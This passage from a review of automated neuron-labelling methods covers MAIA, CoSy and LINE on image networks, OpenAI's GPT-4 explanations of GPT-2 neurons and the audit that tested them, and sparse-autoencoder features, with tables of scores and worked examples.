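(For MAIA on DINO, the paper prints an average of 0.54 for unrelated images, but its results for individual layers average −0.22, which is the figure used here.)

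MAIA beats MILAN on all three networks and comes close to the experts on DINO. But CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, does slightly better than MAIA on the other two. All the methods do poorly on early layers. In the first group of residual layers in ResNet-152, images that fit MAIA's labels had an average activation of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for unrelated images. The experts' labels did worse, with averages of 0.46 for images that fit and 0.64 for unrelated ones.

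The researchers also built 85 artificial units whose correct labels they knew, such as one that responds to a dog only with a leash. Judges who compared pairs of labels with the correct answer preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time and to the experts' 53 per cent.

In a further test, MAIA selected units that were useful for recognising dogs. The classifier's training images had paired each breed with a particular background, and the test images changed the pairings. Using only the 22 units that MAIA classed as independent of the background raised accuracy from 73.1 to 83.7 per cent. Using units chosen with MILAN gave 78.6 per cent.

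MAIA's experiments can also lead it to poor labels. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more than any of the top images, then stopped and wrote a label specific to that picture. Its instructions may encourage this, because they ask for the concepts that activate the unit most and let it revise its hypotheses only when an activation is higher than before. It can therefore easily ignore weaker responses to other themes. The image tools also fail at times, for example by leaving in an object that MAIA tried to remove.

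*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools to find the visual attributes that a model relies on, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label units, with a limit of 25 rounds. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (2026), Lad, Franke and colleagues ran a related test on neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, using computer models of the neurons. They described what suppresses each neuron as well as what activates it. For 97.6 per cent of neurons in area V4, images generated from the descriptions of what suppresses the neuron lowered its response below the 5th percentile of its responses to natural images.

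### CoSy

MAIA's evaluation depends on which other labels are in the pool. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) scores each label separately. An image generator makes pictures from the label, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. The main score is the AUC for telling the generated pictures from the control photographs by the neuron's activations. A second score is the difference in average activation between the two sets, in standard deviations of the control activations.

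As a check, Kopf and colleagues scored class names as labels for the output units of four classifiers. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones had 0.44 to 0.49, close to chance.

They then compared three methods on hidden units in six networks. MILAN's average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, and CLIP-Dissect's from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, the formula search by Bykov and colleagues, scored from 0.73 to 0.96 with one concept per label, but it has an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC. MILAN's low scores are partly due to labels such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard to draw. A person might still find "white areas" informative, so the scores may understate the quality of some MILAN labels.

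An invented example shows which errors each kind of test can detect. Suppose that, of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 show animals, including 100 that show cats, and 100 show cars. A unit has an activation of 2 on cats, 1 on cars and 0 on everything else, so its top 15 images are all of cats. For the AUC, suppose that one in ten generated animals is a cat, "cat or car" produces equal numbers of each, and ties count as half.

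| Label | Recall | Precision | Top 15 images that fit | CoSy's AUC | Correlation over all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 0.995 | 0.89 |
| cat or car | 1 | 1 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| animal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The top images include no cars, so they don't show that "cat" has low recall. They also include no animals that leave the unit inactive, so they don't show that "animal" has low precision.

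CoSy detects the low precision of "animal", since most generated animals do not activate the unit. But it does not test recall, and it ranks "cat" slightly above the correct label. It generates no cars for the label "cat", and cars are too rare among the control photographs to affect the score. Correlation over all the photographs ranks the correct label first.

### LINE and the current CoSy scores

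*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test much like CoSy to find labels. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, a language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five images of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model then summarises the top three concepts, and the summary is scored too. The highest-scoring concept becomes the label.

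For one unit, the scoreboard included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model then proposed "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. On average, 25 per cent of the final labels were concepts that the language model had proposed and that were not in the starting vocabulary.

LINE has the best scores in a comparison on CoSy that used 100 units from each of six networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to score how well each unit's label fits each photograph, and measured the correlation between those scores and the unit's activations.

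| Method | CoSy's AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

Describe-and-Dissect has a language model summarise captions of a unit's top images. A bug in its code affected its results on two of the networks. The scores for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because Kopf and colleagues had added the names of the networks' own classes to the two methods' vocabularies and Zaigrajew and colleagues did not.

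LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the unit, and CoSy gives high scores to such labels, so LINE's high AUC is not surprising. Both also used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed higher than the other methods'. LINE also ranks first by the correlations, which involve no generated pictures, but these are all close to zero, and Describe-and-Dissect ranks second by them instead of last.

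The search shares CoSy's weakness with recall. If a unit responds to cats more strongly than to cars, a label that names both scores lower than one that names only cats. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE may explore only one theme of a polysemantic unit.

### Human ratings over the whole dataset

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to mark which images a label covered, using images from the full range of a unit's activations. The researchers then estimated the correlation between the workers' answers and those activations.

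They estimated that rating every image would cost about $600 per label. To reduce this cost, they used SigLIP to guess which images the label covers, and mainly showed workers the images that would affect the correlation most. They then reweighted the answers to correct for this selection. With 90 images and two workers per image, each label cost 72 cents.

They rated five methods on 100 units in each of two ImageNet classifiers, with one concept or description per label.

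| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

MILAN did too poorly in an automatic screening to be worth the cost of human ratings. The same research group developed the two best methods and the one that came last.

MAIA ranked below CLIP-Dissect even though it used a newer language model than in 2024 and cost $65 to $116 per 100 units. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models focus on the strongest activations, and so produce labels too specific to cover the weaker ones. The quality of these methods' labels also varies more from unit to unit. Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations was designed to fit the whole range of activations.

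Even its correlation of 0.195 is low, partly because many units have more than one theme. Linear Explanations can also combine concepts, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Using about two concepts per unit raised its score on one of the classifiers from 0.30 to 0.35 in the automatic screening. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language models to do better on the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations using units with fewer themes. For such units, the top images should be a better guide to everything the unit responds to.

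## GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 neurons and their first audit, 2023

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote a sentence about each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. GPT-4 needed only instructions and a few worked examples, whereas MILAN had needed human descriptions as training data. GPT-4 also helped to grade each sentence by using it to predict the neuron's activations. This gave written labels an automatic score based on activations rather than on similarity to a human caption.

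### Explain, simulate and score

GPT-2 XL processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has 48 layers, each with 6,400 neurons in its MLP, the part of the layer that works on one token position at a time. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. For a neuron that GPT-4 labelled "days of the week", the steps are as follows.

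1. The researchers run 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model. Each excerpt has 64 tokens, and they record the neuron's activation on every one.
2. They pick the five excerpts that contain the highest activations.
3. GPT-4, as the explainer, receives these excerpts as a list of tokens with the activation beside each token. It writes a short description, "days of the week".
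4. GPT-4, as the simulator, receives the description and some new excerpts without their activations. It predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token.
5. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and true activations over all tokens in the new excerpts. This is the simulation score.

(Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give slightly different figures for the first two steps, 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.)

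Suppose the scoring text is "We meet on Tuesday again Thursday was cold and wet" (ten tokens), and the neuron is active on "Tuesday" but not on "Thursday".

| | We | meet | on | Tuesday | again | Thursday | was | cold | and | wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

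The correlation is 0.67. If the text had "it" in place of "Thursday", the correlation would be 1. Predicting 10 instead of 8 on "Tuesday" does not lower the correlation, because correlation ignores the scale of the predictions.

A label could get a high score because GPT-4 can decode it, even if it means little to a person. To rule this out, Bills and colleagues checked that people also preferred the higher-scoring labels.

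### Which excerpts to score on

The score depends heavily on the choice of excerpts in step 4. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Bills and colleagues used both random-only scoring, which uses five random excerpts, and top-and-random scoring, which adds five that activate the neuron strongly.

Random excerpts alone are a poor test because most neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, five excerpts of 64 tokens have only about a 3 per cent chance of including an active token, and without one there is no activity to predict. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for adding top excerpts. A polysemantic neuron may have no short description that fits everything it does, and the top excerpts at least show whether the method can describe its strongest activity.

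The test is biased towards activity in the top excerpts, which contain nearly all of its active tokens. A predictor can also get credit just for telling the top excerpts from the others. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule based only on which five excerpts are the top ones beats GPT-4's simulator, averaging 0.227 against 0.160 on 400 neurons.

### Ablation scoring

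Correlation gives no extra weight to tokens on which the neuron affects GPT-2's output. Bills and colleagues therefore devised a second score that measures the effect on the output. They replace the neuron's true activations with the simulator's predictions, let GPT-2 finish its computation, and compare its predictions of the next token with the original ones. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

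ablation score = 1 − E[ D( m(x, n = s(x)), m(x) ) ] / E[ D( m(x, n = μ), m(x) ) ]

- m(x) is GPT-2's probabilities for the next token at each position in text x.
- m(x, n = s(x)) is the same, with neuron n set to the simulated activations s(x).
- m(x, n = μ) is the same, with the neuron fixed at its average activation μ over all tokens.
- D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over positions. It measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are identical.
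- E is the average over texts.

Suppose fixing the neuron at its average changes the output by 0.004, and using the simulated activations changes it by 0.001. The score is then 1 − 0.001/0.004 = 0.75. A label scores 0 if its predictions do only as well as the average, and below 0 if they do worse.

Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. However, a neuron with little effect on GPT-2's output can still get a high ablation score, because the score divides by that effect.

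### Most neurons scored poorly

OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives the average as about 0.15. Scores were lower in later layers. OpenAI adds that most of the well-explained neurons "are not very interesting", and that the researchers found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain.

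Some neurons respond to particular tokens whatever the context, and can be described with little more than a list of words. To see how much of a neuron's activity depends only on the current token, Bills and colleagues replaced the simulator with a lookup table of the neuron's average activation on each token. They also had GPT-4 write labels from the top entries in the table. Comparing neurons with these baselines helped Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, find more complex neurons, such as some that respond to similes.

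The researchers varied each of the three models in turn. Atkinson and Feucht summarise the results:

- Scores rose slowly as the explainer got larger.
- Larger simulators made better predictions, but not as good as those of people.
- Scores fell sharply as the subject model, the one whose neurons they were labelling, got larger.

The third result was the most discouraging, because OpenAI hoped to eventually use the method on its largest models. The company suggested that the result may be due to later layers being harder to explain.

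*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that explanations written by people scored higher than GPT-4's but were also poor. A better explainer could therefore have solved only part of the problem. The rest must come from the simulator, the limits of a short sentence, or the neurons themselves.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would improve the explanations. The original prompt listed every token with its activation, which made the text hard to follow and about four times as long. Their "Highlight" prompt put brackets around the most active tokens in the plain text, and their "Summary" prompt listed those tokens after the text. These are the average simulation scores on randomly chosen neurons, with a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

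| Prompt | Tokens in the prompt | GPT-3.5 as explainer | GPT-4 as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |

The shorter prompts clearly helped GPT-3.5, but made no significant difference to GPT-4. They saved money without solving the problem of low scores.

Lee and colleagues also labelled neurons whose original score was above 0.35. With the original prompt and GPT-4 as explainer, the new labels scored 0.23 on average. The weaker simulator probably explains part of the drop, and chance may explain another part, since neurons picked for a high score on a few excerpts tend to score lower on others.

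### Attempts to raise the scores

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that giving the explainer the five top excerpts worked best. Adding more did not help much, and including weaker activations lowered the score. The weaker activations may still be meaningful. Top-and-random scoring includes few of them, so a label that covers them gains little.

OpenAI describes three changes that raised scores. One was a larger explainer. Another was revision by counterexample, in which GPT-4 proposed texts that might contradict its label and then revised the label according to the neuron's activations on them. MAIA later used a similar loop for image neurons. The third was to train the subject model with a different activation function. (In image networks, too, the activation function affects how well concepts line up with single units.)

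The largest gain came from giving up on neurons. Bills and colleagues looked for directions, or weighted sums of a layer's neurons, that were easy to explain. They started from a random direction and repeated two steps:

1. Write a label for the direction and simulate its activations, as for a neuron.
2. Hold the simulated activations fixed and adjust the weights so that the direction's true activations correlate better with them.

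In layer 10, the directions they found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5 per cent of the neurons.

The comparison favours the directions, because the procedure maximises the same correlation that the score measures. With the predictions fixed, finding the weights that give the highest correlation is equivalent to fitting a linear regression of the predictions on the layer's activations. So the second step changes the unit to fit the label, and there are many ways to do this in a layer with thousands of neurons. A high score shows that the layer contains information about, for example, days of the week, but not that GPT-2 uses this direction. Still, the size of the gap suggests that single neurons are a poor choice of unit for this kind of label.

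### An audit of the best labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the labels that looked most successful. It sampled 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700, or 0.6 per cent of the total, whose labels scored at least 0.8.

The auditors interpreted each label as the strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits the label and on no others. They tested this claim with two sets of sentences per neuron.

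- To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each. They then checked whether the neuron was active on those words.
- To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the label.

Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found over 95 per cent valid. They removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

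Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so on average a neuron was inactive on about a third of the strings its label covered, and the label missed half the strings that activated the neuron. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the labels do contain information about their neurons. But the labels tested were the best 0.6 per cent, and they still judged it risky to rely on them.

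The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so within this group a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label. The score may still be useful across all neurons, because every label in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

The recall test is also demanding because it counts a neuron as active at any value above zero, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. The original score uses correlation, which gives strong activations far more weight. A label that describes only a neuron's strongest activity can therefore do well on the original score and badly in the audit. La Rosa and colleagues saw a similar contrast in image networks between the strongest activations and the full range.

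### What the labels got wrong

The label "days of the week" did not fully match its neuron's activity. The neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it was inactive on some day names that did not follow "on", as in a sentence that begins "Thursday is usually reserved". A better label might mention the word "on", although the neuron was also active on "every Wednesday".

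GPT-4 labelled another neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". The neuron's activations were similar for both kinds of adjective. It seems to respond to the size of a change, whether small or large, but GPT-4 wrote the label from a few top excerpts and mentioned only small changes.

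They inspected 100 labels with recall errors and found at least six like this, including a label about the word "below" for a neuron that was also active on "above". More often, the strings the label missed were unrelated to it but shared a theme of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

Precision was higher for labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, than for the rest, at 0.78 compared with 0.62.

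### How a half-wrong label keeps a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use an example to show how a label can score at least 0.8 and still be inaccurate. If a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001", the label's precision is 0.5, because the neuron is inactive on half of what the label covers.

Top-and-random scoring uses ten excerpts. The five top ones all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts activity there. The mistake can lower the score only if a "2001" appears, and that will normally have to happen in the five random excerpts. If a share p of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

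1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", this is about 0.5 per cent. The half-wrong label gets a perfect score the other 99.5 per cent of the time, provided the simulator follows the label exactly. (In practice the risk is somewhat higher, because a text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001 as well.)

Even if "2001" does appear, the score does not fall by much. Suppose that each of the top excerpts contains "2000" once, with the same activation each time, and that the ten excerpts have 640 tokens in all. The correlation is then:

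| Times "2001" appears in the ten excerpts | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.79 |

The label would fall below 0.8 only after three appearances. Testing precision requires texts chosen because they fit the label, and Huang and colleagues built their first set of sentences this way.

Leo Gao, one of Bills's colleagues on the project, found a neuron that responds to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that a label covering every "stop" gets a high score for this neuron. It concludes that the score "disproportionately depends on recall", and adds that measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator would be extremely expensive.

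The score depends on recall among the strongest activations. If the neuron also responds weakly to an unrelated theme, that theme will not be among them and will rarely appear in five random excerpts, so a label can score above 0.8 and still miss half the strings that activate its neuron.

SASC, a method from the same year by Singh, Hsu and colleagues, avoids the precision problem. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, a language model summarises the short phrases that activate a unit most, then writes new texts that fit the summary. The score is how much more active the unit is on these texts than on ordinary text. If the label were "years 2000 and 2001", the new texts would probably include "2001", and the unit's low activations would reduce the score. On artificial units with known themes, SASC found the right theme 88 per cent of the time, or about 67 per cent with a restricted set of texts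 or a lot of added noise. Like CoSy's score for image units, SASC's score does not measure recall.

### Do the labelled neurons carry the concept?

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons for the concepts in their labels. They used interchange interventions, which copy a neuron's activation from one input into the model's processing of another.

For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001" and "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from the first prompt into the second should change the answer from "2024" to "2001". If the answer stays the same, the neuron does not control the year in this task.

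They chose six broad concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. Together these cover about 80,000 labels, or 27 per cent of the total. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres for numbers or naming a country's capital for locations. GPT-2 XL could solve every task on the inputs used. Each test used 256 pairs of prompts, and the score was the share of pairs in which the answer changed as expected.

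Because one neuron was unlikely to be enough, they copied groups of neurons, from 1 per cent of a layer up to all of it. They compared three ways of choosing the group:

- neurons whose GPT-4 labels mention the concept, with the highest-scoring labels first;
- neurons chosen at random;
- neurons that are active on words for the concept and inactive on the other words in the test prompts.

The third method did far better than the other two. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as random ones on most tasks, except with numbers, where they beat random ones but remained far behind the third method. Someone who wanted to edit what GPT-2 does with locations would do little better using the labels than picking neurons at random.

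Copying an entire layer did affect the answers, especially in the first layer. There, the 20 per cent of neurons ranked highest by the third method accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. That is still more than a thousand neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which copying a single neuron changed the answer.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the labels. The third method picks neurons by their activations on the test prompts, whereas the labels come from other text. Grouping thousands of labels under "numbers" also discards their details, so the group can include neurons, such as one for years in the 1980s, that may have no role in converting miles. But neither point explains why labelled neurons usually did no better than random ones.

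In the first part of the audit, Huang and colleagues also tested how widely these concepts are spread. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of several neurons to predict whether a string fit a label. They used either the neurons with the most similar labels or random neurons from a layer.

| Neurons used | F1 with similar labels | F1 with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
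| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the labels made little difference. Dalvi and colleagues had likewise found that information about parts of speech was spread widely across the neurons of translation models.

### Sentences that need explaining

Huang and colleagues also question whether English is suitable for labels. One of GPT-4's labels is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether this predicts activity on a question mark. More than 30 per cent of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might include all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" is unclear about whether 2003 is included.

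A reader can stretch a vague natural-language label to fit almost any result, which makes the label hard to prove wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead, such as a programming language. Mu and Andreas's formulas had already avoided this vagueness by making exact predictions, but unlike natural-language labels, they could not name a theme missing from the list of concepts, as with the vertical-rails unit.

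### The limits that OpenAI stated

The audit found less than a reader might expect from labels with scores above 0.8, but it contradicts little that Bills and colleagues had claimed. OpenAI described a score of 0.8 as meaning that "according to GPT‑4" the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. That leaves out weaker activations, and the qualification makes clear that the verdict depends on the simulator. OpenAI also called the released labels imperfect and listed several limits:

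- A neuron may be too complex for a short description. It may respond to many concepts, or to one that people have no word for.
- The labels describe which texts activate a neuron, but not what the neuron does next. A neuron that is active on full stops might help GPT-2 to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.
- The method finds correlations without explaining what produces them, so even a high-scoring label could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.
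- The whole procedure needs a lot of computation.

Given the second limit, the result of the interventions was to be expected, since the labels were never meant to describe a neuron's effects. The third limit is a milder version of the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown in BERT, where labels changed from one ordinary corpus to another. The main weakness the audit found in the score is that it rarely penalises overly broad labels, which none of these limits covers. Gao had noticed that the labels were too broad, but the headline count of over 1,000 well-explained neurons still relied on that score.

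Huang and colleagues thank two of the OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Henk Tillman, for discussing the audit's framework with them.

### How much came from work on image networks

The first half of OpenAI's method, which turns top-activating examples into a written description, closely resembles MILAN. Part of the OpenAI team knew the vision research well. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and Gabriel Goh, another of the ten authors, had spent years studying the neurons of image networks.

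Both co-wrote Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Zoom In*, which discusses the polysemantic cat-and-car neuron, and Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which studies neurons in CLIP. The 2021 paper cites Network Dissection and the 2014 study with crowd workers. For that paper, Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images and found that neurons sometimes behave differently at medium and strong activations, so at least one member of the team had already seen, in images, why the strongest activations can mislead.

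However, this group came from a different branch of vision research than Network Dissection and MILAN. Bau Lab's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, distinguish the two approaches. One, which Chris Olah developed further, is to generate an image that activates a neuron as much as possible. The other is to measure which existing images activate it.

Olah's group also studied each neuron in far more depth. *Zoom In* gives seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. For example, the group drew artificial curves, rotated images until the neurons stopped responding, and wrote a set of weights by hand that behaved much like the original neurons. GPT-4 labelled 307,200 neurons, but the evidence for each label was a correlation over a few excerpts.

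Later papers treat OpenAI's method and the earlier automatic methods for vision models as one line of work. Lee and colleagues, who include the creators of CLIP-Dissect, call OpenAI's method "a similar approach". Huang and colleagues cite MILAN beside it as an earlier way to describe neurons at scale, and Chen writes that unit description "began in vision". But OpenAI's own summary contrasts the new method with manual inspection and does not mention the automatic methods of the previous six years.

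Researchers also returned to vision. Atkinson and Feucht present MAIA as extending the OpenAI method to images and adding experiments. In August 2023, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* followed up on work by Goh and colleagues and found neurons that respond to image content in a transformer trained only on text. Changing these neurons could remove concepts from the model's captions.

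The link with earlier research on language models is weaker. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied the same models with little contact. The older one grew out of natural language processing and had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. Its members, including Na, Dalvi and their colleagues, were already labelling neurons. The newer one called its work mechanistic interpretability, a term Olah coined in 2020 to distinguish his approach from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that his approach was new in vision, but that when the group turned to language models in 2021, it was continuing an existing field, often without knowing it.

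Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the newer community shared most of its results on blogs and forums until mid-2023, and that many of its members came from outside language research or machine learning altogether. Researchers in the older community complained on social media that the newcomers kept reinventing their tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe also say that many in the older community did not know about the work appearing outside the usual journals and conferences.

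Their history covers the field as a whole, so it is not evidence of what the OpenAI team had read, but it is consistent with where the work appeared. OpenAI published its method on its own website, and the audit appeared a few months later at BlackboxNLP. The evidence suggests that the method continued directly from vision research, through the people involved and the use of top-activating examples. There is no comparable overlap in authorship with earlier work on text neurons, so independent rediscovery is more likely in that case.

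## Labels for sparse-autoencoder features, from 2023

Bills and colleagues got much higher scores from directions than from neurons, but only by adjusting each direction to fit its label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead finds directions before they are labelled. It is a small network trained to rewrite a language model's activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. From autumn 2023, researchers labelled these features with nearly the same explainer and simulator that OpenAI had used on neurons.

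### Why the unit changed

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No short label fits such a neuron, however good the explainer. They suspect that a neuron responds to such unrelated things because of superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each one its own direction, spread over many neurons. These directions interfere with one another, but only slightly if few are in use at a time.

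The group, at the AI company Anthropic, first tried to prevent the problem by training models in which very few neurons are active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A toy model shows why. Suppose a text contains one of four equally common things, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only one thing, the model predicts that thing's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for two things, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. So the group stopped trying to change the model's neurons and looked for better units in its activations.

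### How a sparse autoencoder works

The version in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, is the simplest. Let x be the list of a layer's activations at one token. The SAE computes an activation cᵢ for each feature and then rebuilds x from them:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Row i of the matrix M is the direction fᵢ, scaled to length 1, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

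‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises feature activity, so most features are inactive on most tokens. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and three features. The feature directions are f₁ = (0.87, 0.5), f₂ = (−0.87, 0.5) and f₃ = (0, −1), and the offsets are zero.

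| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1.73 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| citation | −1.73 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| dialogue | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| citation in Korean | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the Korean text, multiplying x by the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, and 2f₁ rebuilds x exactly. Neuron 2 has the same activation for Korean and citations, so it is polysemantic, while each feature responds to one kind of text.

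The three directions add up to zero, so feature activations of 3, 1 and 1 would rebuild the Korean text equally well. The penalty would then be 5α instead of 2α, so training leads to the sparser solution. The last row shows an error caused by packing three features into two neurons. When two of the features occur together, their activations come out at 1 instead of 2, and the SAE rebuilds only half of x.

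A feature has one activation per token, just as a neuron does. The existing method for labelling and scoring neurons therefore needed no changes.

### Features against neurons and other directions

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Their labelling protocol has five steps.

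1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the feature's activation on every token and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4 with the activation of each token. GPT-4 writes the label.
3. Have GPT-3.5 predict the activations, from the label alone, on five other top fragments and five random ones in which the activation varies.
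4. Compute the simulation score, as for neurons.
5. Skip the feature if its activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

They used GPT-3.5 as the simulator because OpenAI's public service did not provide the token probabilities that the method needs from GPT-4.

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 SAE features per layer against four alternatives: the individual numbers of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA finds those whose values look least like random noise. SAE features scored far higher than all four alternatives in the early layers. By the fifth of the six layers, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer SAE features had almost no advantage. The individual numbers of the residual stream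 scored no better than random directions.

The decline may occur because SAEs work less well in later layers. Features there may also be harder to label from the input, because they mainly affect which token the model predicts next.

Even in an early layer, the scores are better than the alternatives but not high. The first five features of layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The label with the negative score, "actions performed by a subject or object", is so vague that it covers most sentences.

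Some features were also narrower than their obvious labels. One responds mainly to apostrophes, and removing it makes the model less likely to predict the "s" in words such as "let's". But it does not respond to many other apostrophes, because other features respond to those in "I'll" and "don't". The label "apostrophes" would therefore have low precision, even though it would fit nearly all of the feature's top examples.

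The features also leave out part of what the model computes, so even perfect labels for all of them would not explain it fully. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with ones rebuilt from the features, the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40.

### Strong and weak activations in Claude 3 Sonnet

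Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and studied 4,096 of the resulting features closely. They scored labels by simulation and concluded that the typical feature is interpretable. For features that correspond to a definite set of tokens, such as those in Arabic script, they could also check a label without a language model by calculating how much more likely those tokens become when the feature is active.

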